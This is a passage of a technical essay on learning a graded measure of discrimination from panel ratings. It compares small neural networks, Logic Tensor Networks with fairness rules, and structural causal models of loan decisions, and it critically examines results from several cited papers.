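| 5 | 50% | 25% | 40% | no difference |

The network's output differs from the rating only in case 3, and the imaginary stakeholders accept the difference. If they had objected, the team could have trained the network for longer or given it other inputs.

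A network of this kind computes several weighted sums of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each, and takes a weighted sum of the results. The paper describes a two-layer network with "64 hidden layers", which presumably means 64 hidden units (the intermediate sums). Each unit has two weights and a constant, which makes 192 numbers, and the output adds 64 weights and a constant of its own. Training fits these 257 numbers to five cases by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

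Case 3 is impossible under the paper's own definitions, because cv equals (1 − prule) times the larger acceptance rate. If cv is 0, the rates are equal and 1 − prule must also be 0. An outcome with 33% in the first column might have acceptance rates of 60% and 40%, which would make cv 20%. The same error recurs in the calculation after the table, which starts from a prule of 77% and a cv of 0% and again reports an output of 19%. A network can be trained on any pair of numbers, so a team should check for impossible inputs before training.

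The network's agreement with the ratings is also weak evidence, because the example uses the same five cases for training and validation, which Krasanakis and Papadopoulos say they did for simplicity. With 257 adjustable numbers, the network could have matched five randomly chosen ratings just as closely. Many large networks have more adjustable numbers than training cases and still predict well, but we can only tell whether this one does by testing it on new cases.

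A simple formula does nearly as well here. The square root of (1 − prule) × cv gives 100%, 45%, 0% and 35% for the four possible cases, all within five points of the actual ratings of 100%, 40%, 0% and 40%. The formula has no adjustable parameters, although knowing the ratings makes it easier to choose one that fits. For the hiring firm described earlier, with rates of 30% and 40%, it gives about 16%. A network should have to beat a baseline like this on cases outside its training data.

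### Holding back one case at a time

When ratings are scarce, setting aside a separate test set leaves too few for training. Leave-one-out testing avoids this by training on all cases except one, predicting the rating for that case, and repeating until each case has been left out once.

The four possible cases show why this matters. Suppose the model is a weighted sum, a × (1 − prule) + b × cv. The best weights for all four cases are about 0.28 and 0.74. The largest error is then 0.08, and the error for case 2 is only 0.02. But fitting the model without case 2 gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and it then predicts 0.68 for case 2 instead of 0.40. Fitted without case 5, it predicts 0.31 for that case instead of 0.40. Fitted without case 1, it predicts 1.47 for that case, which is above the maximum truth value of 1.

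If several people rated the same case, researchers must hold out all of their ratings together, or they will test the model on a case it was trained on. To test how well the model predicts the views of new people, they should hold out one person's ratings at a time instead. It also helps to train the network several times from different random starting values. If the resulting networks predict different ratings for a case, the existing ratings don't determine the answer, so that case is a good one to show the panel next.

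### What the network sees and what it may return

Unless the two acceptance rates are equal, the network can in principle recover both from cv and prule. Dividing cv by 1 − prule gives the larger rate (0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40 for the hiring firm), and subtracting cv from that gives the smaller one.

The network cannot recover which group has which rate, because both measures ignore direction. It must therefore return the same value whether women or men fare worse. If the predicate is "this outcome discriminates against women", the inputs should instead be the women's rate and the men's rate. The measures also omit the number of decisions behind each rate and the applicants' qualifications. If the panel gives clearly different ratings to two cases with identical inputs, more training cannot make the network reproduce both, and the team needs to find out what the panel noticed.

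Raw outcomes would keep all this information. But a network that receives a list of individual decisions has to learn that the order of the applicants is irrelevant and that shares matter more than totals, which takes far more examples. With a few dozen cases, group rates plus one or two features that panel members mention in their comments seem a better choice.

To avoid outputs such as 1.47, most networks pass their final sum z through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which always lies between 0 and 1 but never reaches either. With strong negation in Gödel or Product logic, an output of just 0.001 would therefore be enough to judge a firm with equal rates completely unfair. One solution is to multiply the output by a factor that shrinks to 0 as the gap between the rates closes.

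The team can also require that the output never fall when the disparity grows. If none of the weights is negative and the bending curve never slopes downwards, raising either measure cannot lower the result. The five outputs in the table happen to follow this rule, but training does not ensure that the network follows it between those points. Building in the rule also makes each answer more useful, because it limits the values the model can give to other cases. The hiring firm, at 25% and 10%, lies above case 4 and below case 5 on both measures, so a model that follows the rule and matches these two ratings must give it a value between 0 and 0.40.

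### Which error to minimise

Training needs a single number that measures how wrong the network is. If the panel's rating is y and the network's output is q, the two usual choices are:

squared error = (y − q)²

cross-entropy = −[y · ln(q) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − q)]

Cross-entropy is best known from yes-or-no labels, but it also works for graded ones, and for a rating of 0.4 both errors are smallest when q is 0.4. (The smallest cross-entropy is then about 0.67, not 0, so a nonzero figure need not mean a bad fit.)

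Cross-entropy penalizes an error of 0.1 about five times as much when the rating is 0 as when it is 0.5, whereas squared error penalizes both equally. Being stricter near 0 and 1 suits E if the team plans to use strong negation. Cross-entropy also corrects large errors faster. If the rating is 0.4 and a sigmoid network returns 0.99, the gradient at the sigmoid's input is about fifty times smaller with squared error, because the sigmoid curve is almost flat there.

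Neither choice preserves disagreement, because both errors are smallest at the panel's average rating. Minimising the absolute error gives the median instead, but if half the panel says 0.2 and the other half 0.8, every value in between has the same error. To predict the whole distribution, the network needs one output per rating option, and training compares these outputs with the share of the panel that chose each option.

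The last check is calibration, which means that when the network rates new cases at about 0.4, for example, the panel's average rating for those cases is also about 0.4. With thirty held-back cases, researchers can compare averages in perhaps three bands of ten, which is enough to notice if the outputs are generally too high or too extreme. Calibration alone proves little, because a model that gave every case the panel's overall average would pass.

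### How many answers are enough

A general guarantee follows from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. Suppose training chooses among N possible formulas, and the team wants to be 95% sure that the average error on the training cases is within 0.05 of the average error on new ones, whichever formula it picks. This many randomly drawn cases are always enough:

n = ln(2N / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²)

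If the formula is a weighted average of two measures, with the weight set in steps of 0.01, N is 101 and n is about 1,660. For a network with 257 numbers stored at the usual 32 bits each, N is 2^8,224 and n is about 1.1 million.

These figures cover the worst possible case, and real projects usually need far fewer answers. The comparison is still useful, since the network's guarantee requires nearly 700 times as many answers as the simple formula's. The network's guarantee also holds only for randomly drawn cases, not for cases chosen to tell opinions apart, so researchers may want some random cases for testing.

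Checking a finished model takes much less data than training one. If its errors typically vary by about ten points from case to case, sixteen new cases are enough to estimate the average error to within about five points. If people's ratings of a case have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of sixteen ratings is uncertain by about 0.05 and the average of four by about 0.1. With 400 answers, one could therefore get precise ratings for 25 cases or rough ones for 100. A network has to learn how E changes across the whole range of outcomes, so covering more cases will generally help it more.

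Experiments offer only loose guidance on how many answers a network needs. The neighbourhood study by Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum needed roughly 450 to 600 rated communities to come close to its full result. No comparable figure exists for ratings of discrimination. A team with fifty answers would do better to start with a formula that has one or two adjustable weights, and move to a network only if it predicts better in leave-one-out testing.

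### Training on rules as well as ratings

Another way to manage with fewer answers is to write down what the panel already agrees on. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, describe a system that trains neural networks on examples and logical rules together. In *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, De Smet and De Raedt (2025) class it as a fuzzy-logic system. Other neurosymbolic systems, such as DeepProbLog, compute the probability that a true-or-false sentence holds. Fuzzy logic suits E better because E is a matter of degree.

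In a Logic Tensor Network, each learned predicate is a neural network whose output passes through a sigmoid. Fuzzy operators combine these outputs into truth values for whole rules. A rule that begins "for all cases" needs a way to combine many truth values into one. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos use the lowest value, so a single exception decides the result. This works poorly for training, since only the worst case would influence the network at each step. Badreddine and colleagues use a smooth average:

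for all = 1 − [((1 − a₁)^p + … + (1 − aₙ)^p) / n]^(1/p)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the truth values for the individual cases, and p sets how strict the rule is. For the values 1, 0.9 and 0.2, p = 1 gives the ordinary average, 0.70, and p = 2 gives 0.53. As p grows, the result approaches 0.2, the lowest value.

Training adjusts the network's weights to make all the rules together as true as possible, by minimising an error equal to 1 minus their combined truth. In the simplest demonstration, Badreddine and colleagues scattered 100 random points over a square and trained a network on 50 of them to recognise points near the centre. They expressed the labels as two rules: every point near the centre satisfies the predicate, and every other point satisfies its negation.

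Graded ratings fit in too. The rule for a case rated r is "E equals r", and its truth value can be 1 − |e − r|. With p = 2, the truth value of "for all rated cases, E equals the rating" is then 1 minus the root-mean-square error. Maximising it gives the same network as minimising the squared error, so the ratings alone lead to an ordinary fit. Rules can then cover cases that nobody has rated, for example:

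- If the two acceptance rates are equal, there is no discrimination.
- If one group always succeeds and the other never does, discrimination is total.
- If the gap widens while the higher rate stays the same, discrimination does not fall.

A computer can generate a thousand pairs of acceptance rates and apply these rules to them, with no further work for the panel.

A rule with a condition should be scored only on the cases that meet the condition, using what Badreddine and colleagues call a guarded quantifier. Suppose a rule applies only to cases with equal rates, 50 of the thousand generated cases have them, and the network wrongly returns 1 for all 50. If the rule is an ordinary implication averaged over all the cases, it counts as fully true for the other 950 and scores 0.95. The guarded version averages over the 50 alone and scores 0.

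Badreddine and colleagues recommend 1 − x + xy as the formula for "x implies y", because it gives gradient descent a usable signal. However, if x and y are both 0.5, the formula gives 0.75, whereas the three logics described earlier all give 1. Under the third rule, a network that returned 0.5 for two similar gaps would therefore incur a penalty, which it could reduce by moving both values towards 0 or 1. This would discourage the intermediate values that a graded predicate needs. An implication that is fully true whenever y is at least x avoids the problem.

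Rules also reflect the opinions of whoever writes them. For example, someone who knows that the rejected women were better qualified than the accepted men would disagree with the harmless-sounding rule "equal rates mean no discrimination". Once the rule covers hundreds of generated cases, that person's few ratings have little effect. The team should have the panel rate several equal-rate cases before adding the rule.

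A trained network may break even an agreed rule. Dickens, Pryor and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) that when rules are only part of the training error, nothing guarantees that predictions will obey them. It is therefore safer to build simple requirements into the network, as with the non-negative weights above, and to use training rules only for requirements that are hard to build in.

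### Fairness research with Logic Tensor Networks

Researchers have already used Logic Tensor Networks for fairness, but in this work the network learns a predicate for the decision itself, such as "this applicant gets the loan". The researchers write the fairness requirement as a fixed rule, without using anyone's ratings of fairness, and the network learns to make decisions that satisfy it.

The clearest example comes from Greco, Alberici and colleagues (2023), in *Declarative Encoding of Fairness in Logic Tensor Networks*. Their classifier C learns from past decisions under one additional rule, where the double arrow means that the two sides should be equally true:

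for all x (x is privileged → C(x)) ↔ for all x (x is unprivileged → C(x))

A weight controls how much this rule counts relative to the past decisions. Greco and colleagues tested the method on three standard data sets: Adult (45,222 census records, with gender as the protected attribute), COMPAS (7,918 defendants, with race) and German (1,000 credit applicants, with gender). In the table, the ratio and difference compare the groups' rates of positive outcomes, so their ideal values are 1 and 0 respectively.

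| Data set | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with it | Ratio without | Ratio with | Difference without | Difference with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.805 | 0.823 | 0.362 | 0.949 | 0.200 | 0.012 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | 0.643 | 0.805 | 0.957 | 0.095 | 0.020 |
| German | 0.675 | 0.699 | 0.907 | 0.966 | 0.067 | 0.021 |

The rates come out almost equal, and accuracy rises slightly. Greco and colleagues suggest that the unconstrained network had overfitted and that the rule restrained it. But the ratios and differences listed as "without" the rule match those in the original records to three decimals. They seem to describe the data rather than the unconstrained classifier's predictions, so the table doesn't show how much difference the rule made. According to its published results, an earlier method that includes the fairness condition directly in the training error was more accurate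 on Adult at comparable levels of fairness.

The printed rule also has the problem that guarded quantifiers solve. Greco and colleagues got their best results with p = 1 and the Gödel implication. With these settings, the implication is fully true for everyone outside the group. If 40% of 160 men and 40% of 40 women are accepted, the side of the rule about men has a truth value of 0.52 and the side about women 0.88, although the acceptance rates are equal. The reported results are close to parity, so the software may average within each group, but anyone who copies the formula should use the guarded version.

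The survey *Neurosymbolic AI and its Taxonomy* (2023) describes an older application in which researchers first train a network without any fairness rule and use its truth values as a proxy for how similar people are. They then retrain it with rules that require the same treatment for comparable members of both groups. According to the survey, this beat the competing methods on three popular data sets by a considerable margin. Its weakness is that a network trained on possibly biased decisions determines who counts as comparable, a judgement a panel could make instead.

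More recent work has changed the rules but not what is learned. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness*, Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues (2025) replace the equal-rates rule with one for counterfactual fairness. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) describe how they believe the data became biased, rather than defining fairness. They write this description as a program in a probabilistic logic language and train the network with the program in place. They report better results than methods tied to a single kind of bias or notion of fairness. All these researchers have to supply the standard themselves, either as a definition of fairness or as an account of how the data became biased, whereas a learned E would supply it from the panel's answers.

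### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can satisfy every rule and still learn the wrong thing. In the crudest case, it satisfies the rules trivially. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) explains that a network can satisfy "P implies Q" by always returning "not P", without learning anything about Q. Similarly, a network that returns 0 for every case fully satisfies both "equal rates mean no discrimination" and "a wider gap never lowers discrimination".

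De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*, predicted how cases in four real event logs would turn out, including a log of sepsis cases. They measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. On the sepsis log, a Logic Tensor Network trained only on past cases scored 69.1. Adding all the expert and automatically extracted rules at once cut the score to 18.8, because the network learned to satisfy the rules in trivial ways.

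Their remedy has two stages. For the first five rounds of training, the past cases get a weight of 0.8 and the rules 0.2, so the network gains little by emptying the rules. The program then drops every rule whose truth value is low or varies widely across cases, and continues training with the rest. This raised the score to 75.8, compared with 70.6 for an ordinary network without logic.

The rules helped most where relevant examples were rare. In a separate test on the sepsis log, only 4% of the training cases complied with the rules, compared with about 32% of the test cases. The two-stage method scored 90.0 and the ordinary network 73.3. On a larger log of traffic fines, where 40% of the training cases complied, the gain was less than one point. This supports using rules to stand in for missing answers, though the outcomes here were recorded facts, not opinions. Dropping rules automatically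 would be unwise for E. If a rule that the panel endorsed conflicts with the panel's ratings, the team should ask the panel about it.

A subtler failure occurs when the final answers are right but the predicates behind them have the wrong meaning. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut and gives the example of a network that learns to read handwritten digits from their sums alone. Suppose the network sees only two examples, a 4 and a 5 with the total 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the total 5. It could read every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4, and both totals would still be correct. There are 60 different readings of the four digits that give the right totals, and only one is intended.

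*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such errors to symmetries in the rules, which let two concepts be swapped without breaking any rule. The fairness formula has this kind of symmetry, because group bias is at most "S and E" and the order of S and E makes no difference. If a panel judged only the overall bias and two networks had to learn S and E from those judgements, a case with s = 0.2 and e = 0.4 would look the same as one with s = 0.4 and e = 0.2. The network labelled "discrimination" could then measure group membership instead. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos avoid this by having stakeholders rate discrimination itself.

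A network's final answers may reveal little about whether it has learned the right concepts. In one test in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), a Logic Tensor Network gave the correct final answer 61% of the time but identified the underlying concepts correctly only 13% of the time. The best pair of remedies raised these figures to 97% and 98%, but neither remedy alone raised concept accuracy above 55%. A team that learns E should therefore test it against held-back ratings of E as well as fairness verdicts.

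Direct ratings are also the only way to choose between predicates that satisfy all the agreed rules. The three rules suggested above exclude a network that always returns 0, because discrimination must be total when one group always succeeds and the other never does. But cv, 1 − prule and the square root of their product all satisfy the three rules. For the hiring firm, they give 0.10, 0.25 and 0.16 respectively.

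## Using a causal model instead of, or alongside, a network

Formulas such as cv and 1 − prule compare acceptance rates, so they return the same value whatever caused the gap. A bank might approve immigrants less often because its program deducts points for being an immigrant, or because immigrants earn less and the program uses income. Some panel members would object to both, and others only to the deduction. A structural causal model, which has arrows from causes to effects and an equation for each effect, can distinguish these two cases.

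Krasanakis and Papadopoulos suggest causal models as an alternative to networks for learning truth values, but they don't say what such a model should describe. It could describe how the bank decides, how panel members arrive at their ratings, or what each panel member believes about the world.

### A loan decision in three equations

Suppose half of the bank's applicants are immigrants. G is 1 for an immigrant and 0 for a local, I is yearly income in thousands of euros, and D is the probability that the program approves the loan:

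G = U_G

I = 40 − 8 × G + U_I

D = 0.02 × I − 0.1 × G − 0.2

U_G and U_I stand for everything the model leaves out. For income, this includes occupation, experience and luck, whose combined effect averages 0 in both groups. The average local therefore earns 40,000 euros and has an approval probability of 0.60, compared with 32,000 euros and 0.34 for the average immigrant.

An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. For example, do(I = 40) gives every applicant an income of 40,000. This cuts the arrow from group to income, but half of the applicants are still immigrants, so the average approval probability is 0.55. The average among applicants who already earn 40,000 would be higher, because a larger share of them are locals.

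A counterfactual concerns a particular person whose actual result is known. Amina is an immigrant who earns 35,000, so her approval probability is 0.40. To find out what it would have been if she were a local, one follows three steps that go back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Abduction: work out the unexplained part of her income. Since 35 = 40 − 8 + U_I, it is 3.
2. Action: set G to 0.
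3. Prediction: recalculate everything that depends on G. Her income becomes 43,000 and her approval probability 0.66.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) applies these steps to a similar example, in which a tax authority predicts fraud from income.

Amina's approval probability rises by 0.26. If her income had stayed at 35,000, the probability would have risen by only 0.10, so the other 0.16 comes from the income she would have had as a local.

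### The size of the change as a truth value

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced a fairness definition based on this comparison in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A decision system is counterfactually fair if, for every person and every possible outcome:

P(outcome if the person were a local, given what we know about them) = P(outcome if the person were an immigrant, given what we know about them)

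People often shorten this to "would the result change if only the group were different?", which leaves out that income changes too. Kusner and colleagues prefer an explicit causal model because purely statistical criteria can't show how the unfairness arises.

The bank fails this test, but it would also fail if the two probabilities were 0.40 and 0.41. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos say that their framework generalises counterfactual fairness to logics not based on probability, but leave the details to future work. This could work through their formula for discrimination, which normally compares the acceptance rates of two groups but can also compare an actual approval probability with a counterfactual one. A "group" in their framework may be one person.

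| Logic | Formula | Amina (0.40 and 0.66) | All immigrants on average (0.34 and 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | difference | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Product | 1 − smaller / larger | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Gödel | 1 − smaller | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The last column suits E better because E describes how the bank treats immigrants in general. The truth value of discrimination in Łukasiewicz logic is therefore 0.26.

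So far the panel has contributed nothing. Its ratings come in when someone has to decide which effects count. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), they describe path-specific counterfactual fairness, which permits some paths from group to decision and blocks others. If the bank may use income without restriction, only the direct effect of 0.10 counts. If the income gap is itself a wrong that the bank should not pass on, the full 0.26 counts. The panel could also settle on something in between:

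e = 0.10 + w × 0.16

A rating of 0.18 would make w equal to 0.5. With several cases, the team can fit w as it would any single adjustable weight. It can also use the two effects as inputs to a small network, in place of cv and 1 − prule. The causal model then splits the gap into its parts, and the network learns how seriously the panel takes each one.

Recent work that combines counterfactual fairness with logic focuses on the calculations. Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues (2026) trained Logic Tensor Networks with a rule for counterfactual fairness, and these were more counterfactually fair than three recent methods on three standard data sets. Their approach accepts counterfactuals from any causal model, so it can't compensate for a bad one.

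Other researchers use ProbLog, a programming language in which logical rules can have probabilities. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) addresses how much computation counterfactuals require in ProbLog. *DeepSWIP* (2026) extends counterfactual reasoning to programs in which a neural network supplies some of the probabilities, and includes a proof of how the network's errors affect the counterfactual answers. A similar result would be useful for a network trained on ratings, whose errors are likely to be large, but someone would still have to supply the causal rules.

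### How panel members arrive at their ratings

A causal model can also describe the raters, with variables for the facts printed on a card, the assumptions a rater makes about those facts, and the rating. A team could use this model to find out which facts change raters' answers.

In ordinary cases, one feature's effect on ratings is hard to isolate because several features differ at once, as in Jung and colleagues' random pairs of defendants. Randomly changing one feature of the cards solves this. Suppose 100 people rate the same hiring gap, and a coin toss decides whether each person's card shows women or men faring worse. Fifty people see each version, and the average rating is 0.45 when women fare worse and 0.35 when men do. Since nothing else differs systematically between the two groups of people, showing women faring worse raises the rating by about 0.10. If individual ratings have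 a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of this difference is 0.04, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The experiment measures an effect but not how it comes about. Perhaps people assume that the rejected women were well qualified and the rejected men were not. To check this, researchers could print the applicants' qualifications on a random half of the cards. If the effect shrinks on those cards, assumptions about qualifications explain part of it.

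### Describing the raters' bias in rules

If researchers know how biased a set of answers is, they can use a causal model to correct them. Adriaensen and colleagues do this for yes-or-no labels with ProbLog4Fairness. In their simplest example, Mary and John can both repay a loan, but only Mary lives in a poor neighbourhood. Under one rule, a bias affects 10% of people from such neighbourhoods. Under another, people get the loan if they can repay it and no bias affects them. Mary's chance of a loan is therefore 0.9 and John's is 1.0.

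During training, a network estimates the probability that each person can repay, and the rules convert this into the probability that the biased records show a loan. For Mary, an estimate of 0.8 becomes 0.72. Training compares this second probability with the recorded decision, so the network can match the biased records without lowering its estimate of Mary's ability to repay.

Adriaensen and colleagues write rules for three kinds of bias:

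- Label bias: a loan officer rejects people because of their group.
- Measurement bias: the records use days worked in the past three years to measure job stability, which puts women who took maternity leave at a disadvantage.
- Historical bias: past discrimination has lowered a group's income, so its members really do default more often.

They first generated artificial data with a known amount of bias. With the correct probabilities in the rules, the network came close to one trained on unbiased data. It also preserved a difference between groups that was not due to bias, whereas the competing methods removed it.

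A more realistic test used records of 856 students. In an earlier study, other researchers had primed annotators against male students and asked them to predict who would pass an exam. Adriaensen and colleagues trained their network on these biased predictions and tested it against the actual exam results. It did better than the other bias-correction methods, but came less close to the ideal than it had on the artificial data. When they used the annotators' predictions as the standard instead, the other methods appeared to be better. A team that tests a corrected model on uncorrected ratings could therefore choose the wrong model.

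Simpler sets of rules sometimes scored higher than the full set, including one that assumed annotators never wrongly predicted a pass. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest that the full set had too little data, since only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed. In a third test, on photographs of celebrities, they corrected labels for whether a person's mouth was slightly open. Allowing for errors linked to smiling, blur and high cheekbones together worked much better than allowing for any one of them.

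All this requires knowing roughly how strong the bias is. Suppose 63% of applicants from poor neighbourhoods get loans. Perhaps 70% can repay and 10% of those are refused because of bias, or 90% can repay and 30% of those are refused. Both fit the records. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore take the bias probabilities from background knowledge, or estimate them from a small set of unbiased labels, instead of letting the network learn them along with everything else. They calculate that 184 such labels are enough to estimate one probability to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. For negative bias, the labels must all come from members of the affected group whose correct label is positive.

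Ratings of discrimination have no equivalent of the exam results. The coin-toss experiment could show that people give 0.45 when women fare worse and 0.35 when men do, but it could not show which rating is right or whether the difference is a bias. A team could add a rule that the group named should make no difference, but that would be a decision about fairness, so the panel should make it.

### When people disagree about causes

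Panel members may also hold different causal models, and survey evidence discussed later suggests that disagreements about fairness are mostly disagreements about causal facts. *Toward A Causal Framework for Modeling Perception* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) describes such differences mathematically. "Causal perception" occurs when two people's causal models of the same information imply probability distributions that differ by more than a chosen threshold. The perception is structural if the people disagree about which arrows exist, and parametrical if they agree about the arrows but disagree about the strength of an effect.

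Their main example has two admissions officers choosing between applicants with the same score from an automated system. One officer believes a person's neighbourhood affects their SAT result (a US college entrance test), for instance because tutoring is expensive. The other sees no such effect. When the officers ask how an applicant would have done coming from a different neighbourhood, only the first adjusts the SAT result, so the two may choose different applicants.

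The loan example shows how such beliefs affect E. Suppose three panel members know the bank's approval rule and all think that effects through income count in full. They differ only in how they think being an immigrant affects income.

| Believed effect on income | Amina's income as a local | Approval probability as a local | Discrimination (Łukasiewicz) | Discrimination (Product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
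| 8,000 less | 43,000 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 4,000 less | 39,000 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| None | 35,000 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Alvarez and Ruggieri also sketch how people might form such models. In categorisation, a person lists what they associate with each variable, such as "tutoring" and "expensive" for the SAT, or "family income" and "school district" for an address. In signification, the person uses these associations to decide whether one variable causes another. Someone who associates nothing with the SAT draws no arrow from the address to the SAT. This part is conceptual, and Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that people may not reason with such explicit causal models.

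Earlier researchers looked for decisions that were fair under several causal models at once. Alvarez and Ruggieri instead keep the models separate and expect the disagreement to continue. They argue that one must choose whose model is the reference before calling anyone's assessment biased. A team that learns E could likewise calculate a value under each member's beliefs, which would also show where the disagreement comes from.

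### Two simulated credit officers

*Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) applies the theory to records of 1,000 German loan applicants. The variables are gender, age, financial status (savings, checking account and housing), the loan's size and duration, and whether the applicant is a good credit risk. Two simulated officers have causal models that are identical except that only one includes a direct arrow from gender to credit risk. Álvarez fitted both models' equations to 700 applicants and compared their results on the other 300.

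The algorithm takes two causal models, an intervention, a measure of distance and a threshold. For a counterfactual comparison, it first works out the part of each applicant's data that each model leaves unexplained. It then sets everyone's gender to the same value, recalculates their predicted credit risk under both models, and measures the distance between the two sets of predictions. If the distance exceeds the threshold, the algorithm reports causal perception. For an interventional comparison, it skips the first step. With several interventions, it combines the distances, for example by averaging them.

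Álvarez tried three distances. The Wasserstein-2 distance measures how far the predictions would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how surprising data from one distribution would be to someone who expected the other. Total variation is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any single event. The table shows averages of the results from setting everyone to female and from setting everyone to male.

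| Distance | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-2 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.591 | 0.039 |
| Total variation | 0.428 | 0.222 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the officers never differ under Wasserstein-2 and always differ under total variation. Under Kullback–Leibler, they differ for interventions but not for counterfactuals. With a threshold of 0.03, they would differ on all six figures. When Álvarez removed the arrow from age to credit risk instead, total variation for interventions reached its maximum of 1, although the Wasserstein-2 distance was again only 0.037. The two models' predictions lay in narrow bands that were close together but hardly overlapped. Álvarez recommends reporting all three distances and a range of thresholds.

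A small shift in the predictions can still change many decisions. Álvarez had each officer approve applicants whose predicted chance of being a good risk was at least 70%. The officer with the direct arrow approved 24% of women and 83.3% of men, a demographic parity gap (difference in approval rates) of −0.594. The other officer approved 43.8% of women and 60.8% of men, a gap of −0.170. They disagreed about 65 of the 300 applicants (21.7%).

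The arrow itself has a modest effect. If a man with a predicted chance of 70% were a woman and nothing else changed, the arrow's fitted weight would reduce that chance to about 61%. The gap in approvals is much larger because many predictions lie close to the cut-off.

Removing an arrow also doesn't guarantee that gender matters less. When Álvarez replaced the equation for credit risk with a more flexible machine learning model, intervening on gender had a larger effect without the direct arrow than with it (a Wasserstein-2 distance of 0.111 against 0.077). The flexible model could recover some of the information about gender from the applicants' finances and loans.

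The officers are computer models, and Álvarez stresses that they do not represent observed human decision-makers. The experiment shows how much one arrow can matter, but not whether real credit officers disagree about it. Their accuracy scores don't show which officer is right either. They scored 0.563 and 0.555, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of applicants.

### What the ratings cannot tell apart

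A panel's ratings leave even more undetermined. Suppose someone rates the loan example at 0.18. They may believe that being an immigrant lowers income by 4,000 and count this effect in full, or believe that it lowers income by 8,000 and count the effect by half. Both give 0.10 + 0.08, so the rating doesn't show whether it reflects a view about the facts or a view about fairness.

More ratings of the same kind would not separate the believed effect from the weight, because in this model the rating depends only on their product. A believed effect of 4,000 with a weight of 1 gives the same rating as 8,000 with a weight of 0.5, for every applicant. The team could ask a different question, such as "What would Amina have earned as a local?", or print an estimate of the effect on the card. If people believe the estimate, the team can infer the weight from their ratings.

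Records of actual loans can help establish the facts, but they rarely determine the direction of every arrow. Suppose the bank ignores group membership, and group and decision are linked only through income. The data would fit a chain from group to income to decision, the same chain in reverse, or a graph in which income causes both. In all three, knowing the group doesn't help predict the decision once income is known. We can use common sense to choose the first, because income doesn't make someone an immigrant and the loan decision comes after the income. Common sense is less helpful for income and neighbourhood, since each can influence the other.

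The number of possible causal graphs grows extremely fast with the number of variables, reaching about 4.2 × 10^18 for ten. Valério and colleagues therefore test a decision system against many plausible graphs. They resample the data, use a program to search for graphs that fit, and calculate counterfactuals under each graph. In a test on artificial data with three variables, one of them group membership, 100 resamples produced 327 graphs, many of them duplicates. Assuming that neither of the other two variables can cause group membership reduced this to 109. This assumption also cut the average variance of the counterfactual scores from 0.0126 to 0.0006 for the simplest of three classifiers.

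Assumptions can also make a result look more certain than it is. When Valério and colleagues assumed there was no arrow from the group to one of the variables, fewer decisions changed when the group changed, and the scores varied even less between graphs. Anyone who disputed that assumption would have no reason to trust the narrower range of scores.

Even the correct graph doesn't determine what would have happened to a particular person. Suppose locals earn 40 + U_I and immigrants earn 32 − U_I, so that whatever raises someone's income as an immigrant would have lowered it as a local. If U_I is spread symmetrically around 0, these equations give each group the same distribution of incomes as the original one. But Amina would now have earned 37,000 as a local, and her truth value in Łukasiewicz logic would fall from 0.26 to 0.14. The average for all immigrants would still be 0.26. This is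 a good reason to calculate E for groups and to be wary of values for individuals.

Popoola and Sheppard argue that no method that only sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs can certify that the model's reasoning is fair. The model could behave like a fair one on every case the auditor tries and differently on others. Their argument concerns tools that explain a model's decisions, but it also applies to a learned E that a team has tested only on cards resembling its training cases.

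### When a causal model is worth the extra assumptions

If the panel rates tables of outcomes, such as 12 of 40 women and 64 of 160 men, a causal model adds little. The tables don't show why the rates differ, so a simple formula or a small network is enough.

A causal model is more useful when the order of the main variables is fairly clear and panel members disagree about which causes excuse a gap. It may have only one or two unknown weights, so it needs few ratings. It can also handle changes that the panel never saw. If the bank halved its deduction for immigrants to 0.05, the model would give a total effect of 0.21 without new ratings. A network trained only on approval rates would register a smaller gap but could not identify which part had shrunk.

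Adriaensen and colleagues cite research in which practitioners found causal models hard to interpret and to fit into their existing systems. Alvarez and Ruggieri discuss a philosophical objection from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who question whether a single variable can capture what an attribute such as gender means in society. The same doubt applies to the loan example. If Amina had been a local, she might have gone to different schools, chosen another career and never needed the loan, but the income equation reduces all this to a difference of 8,000 euros.

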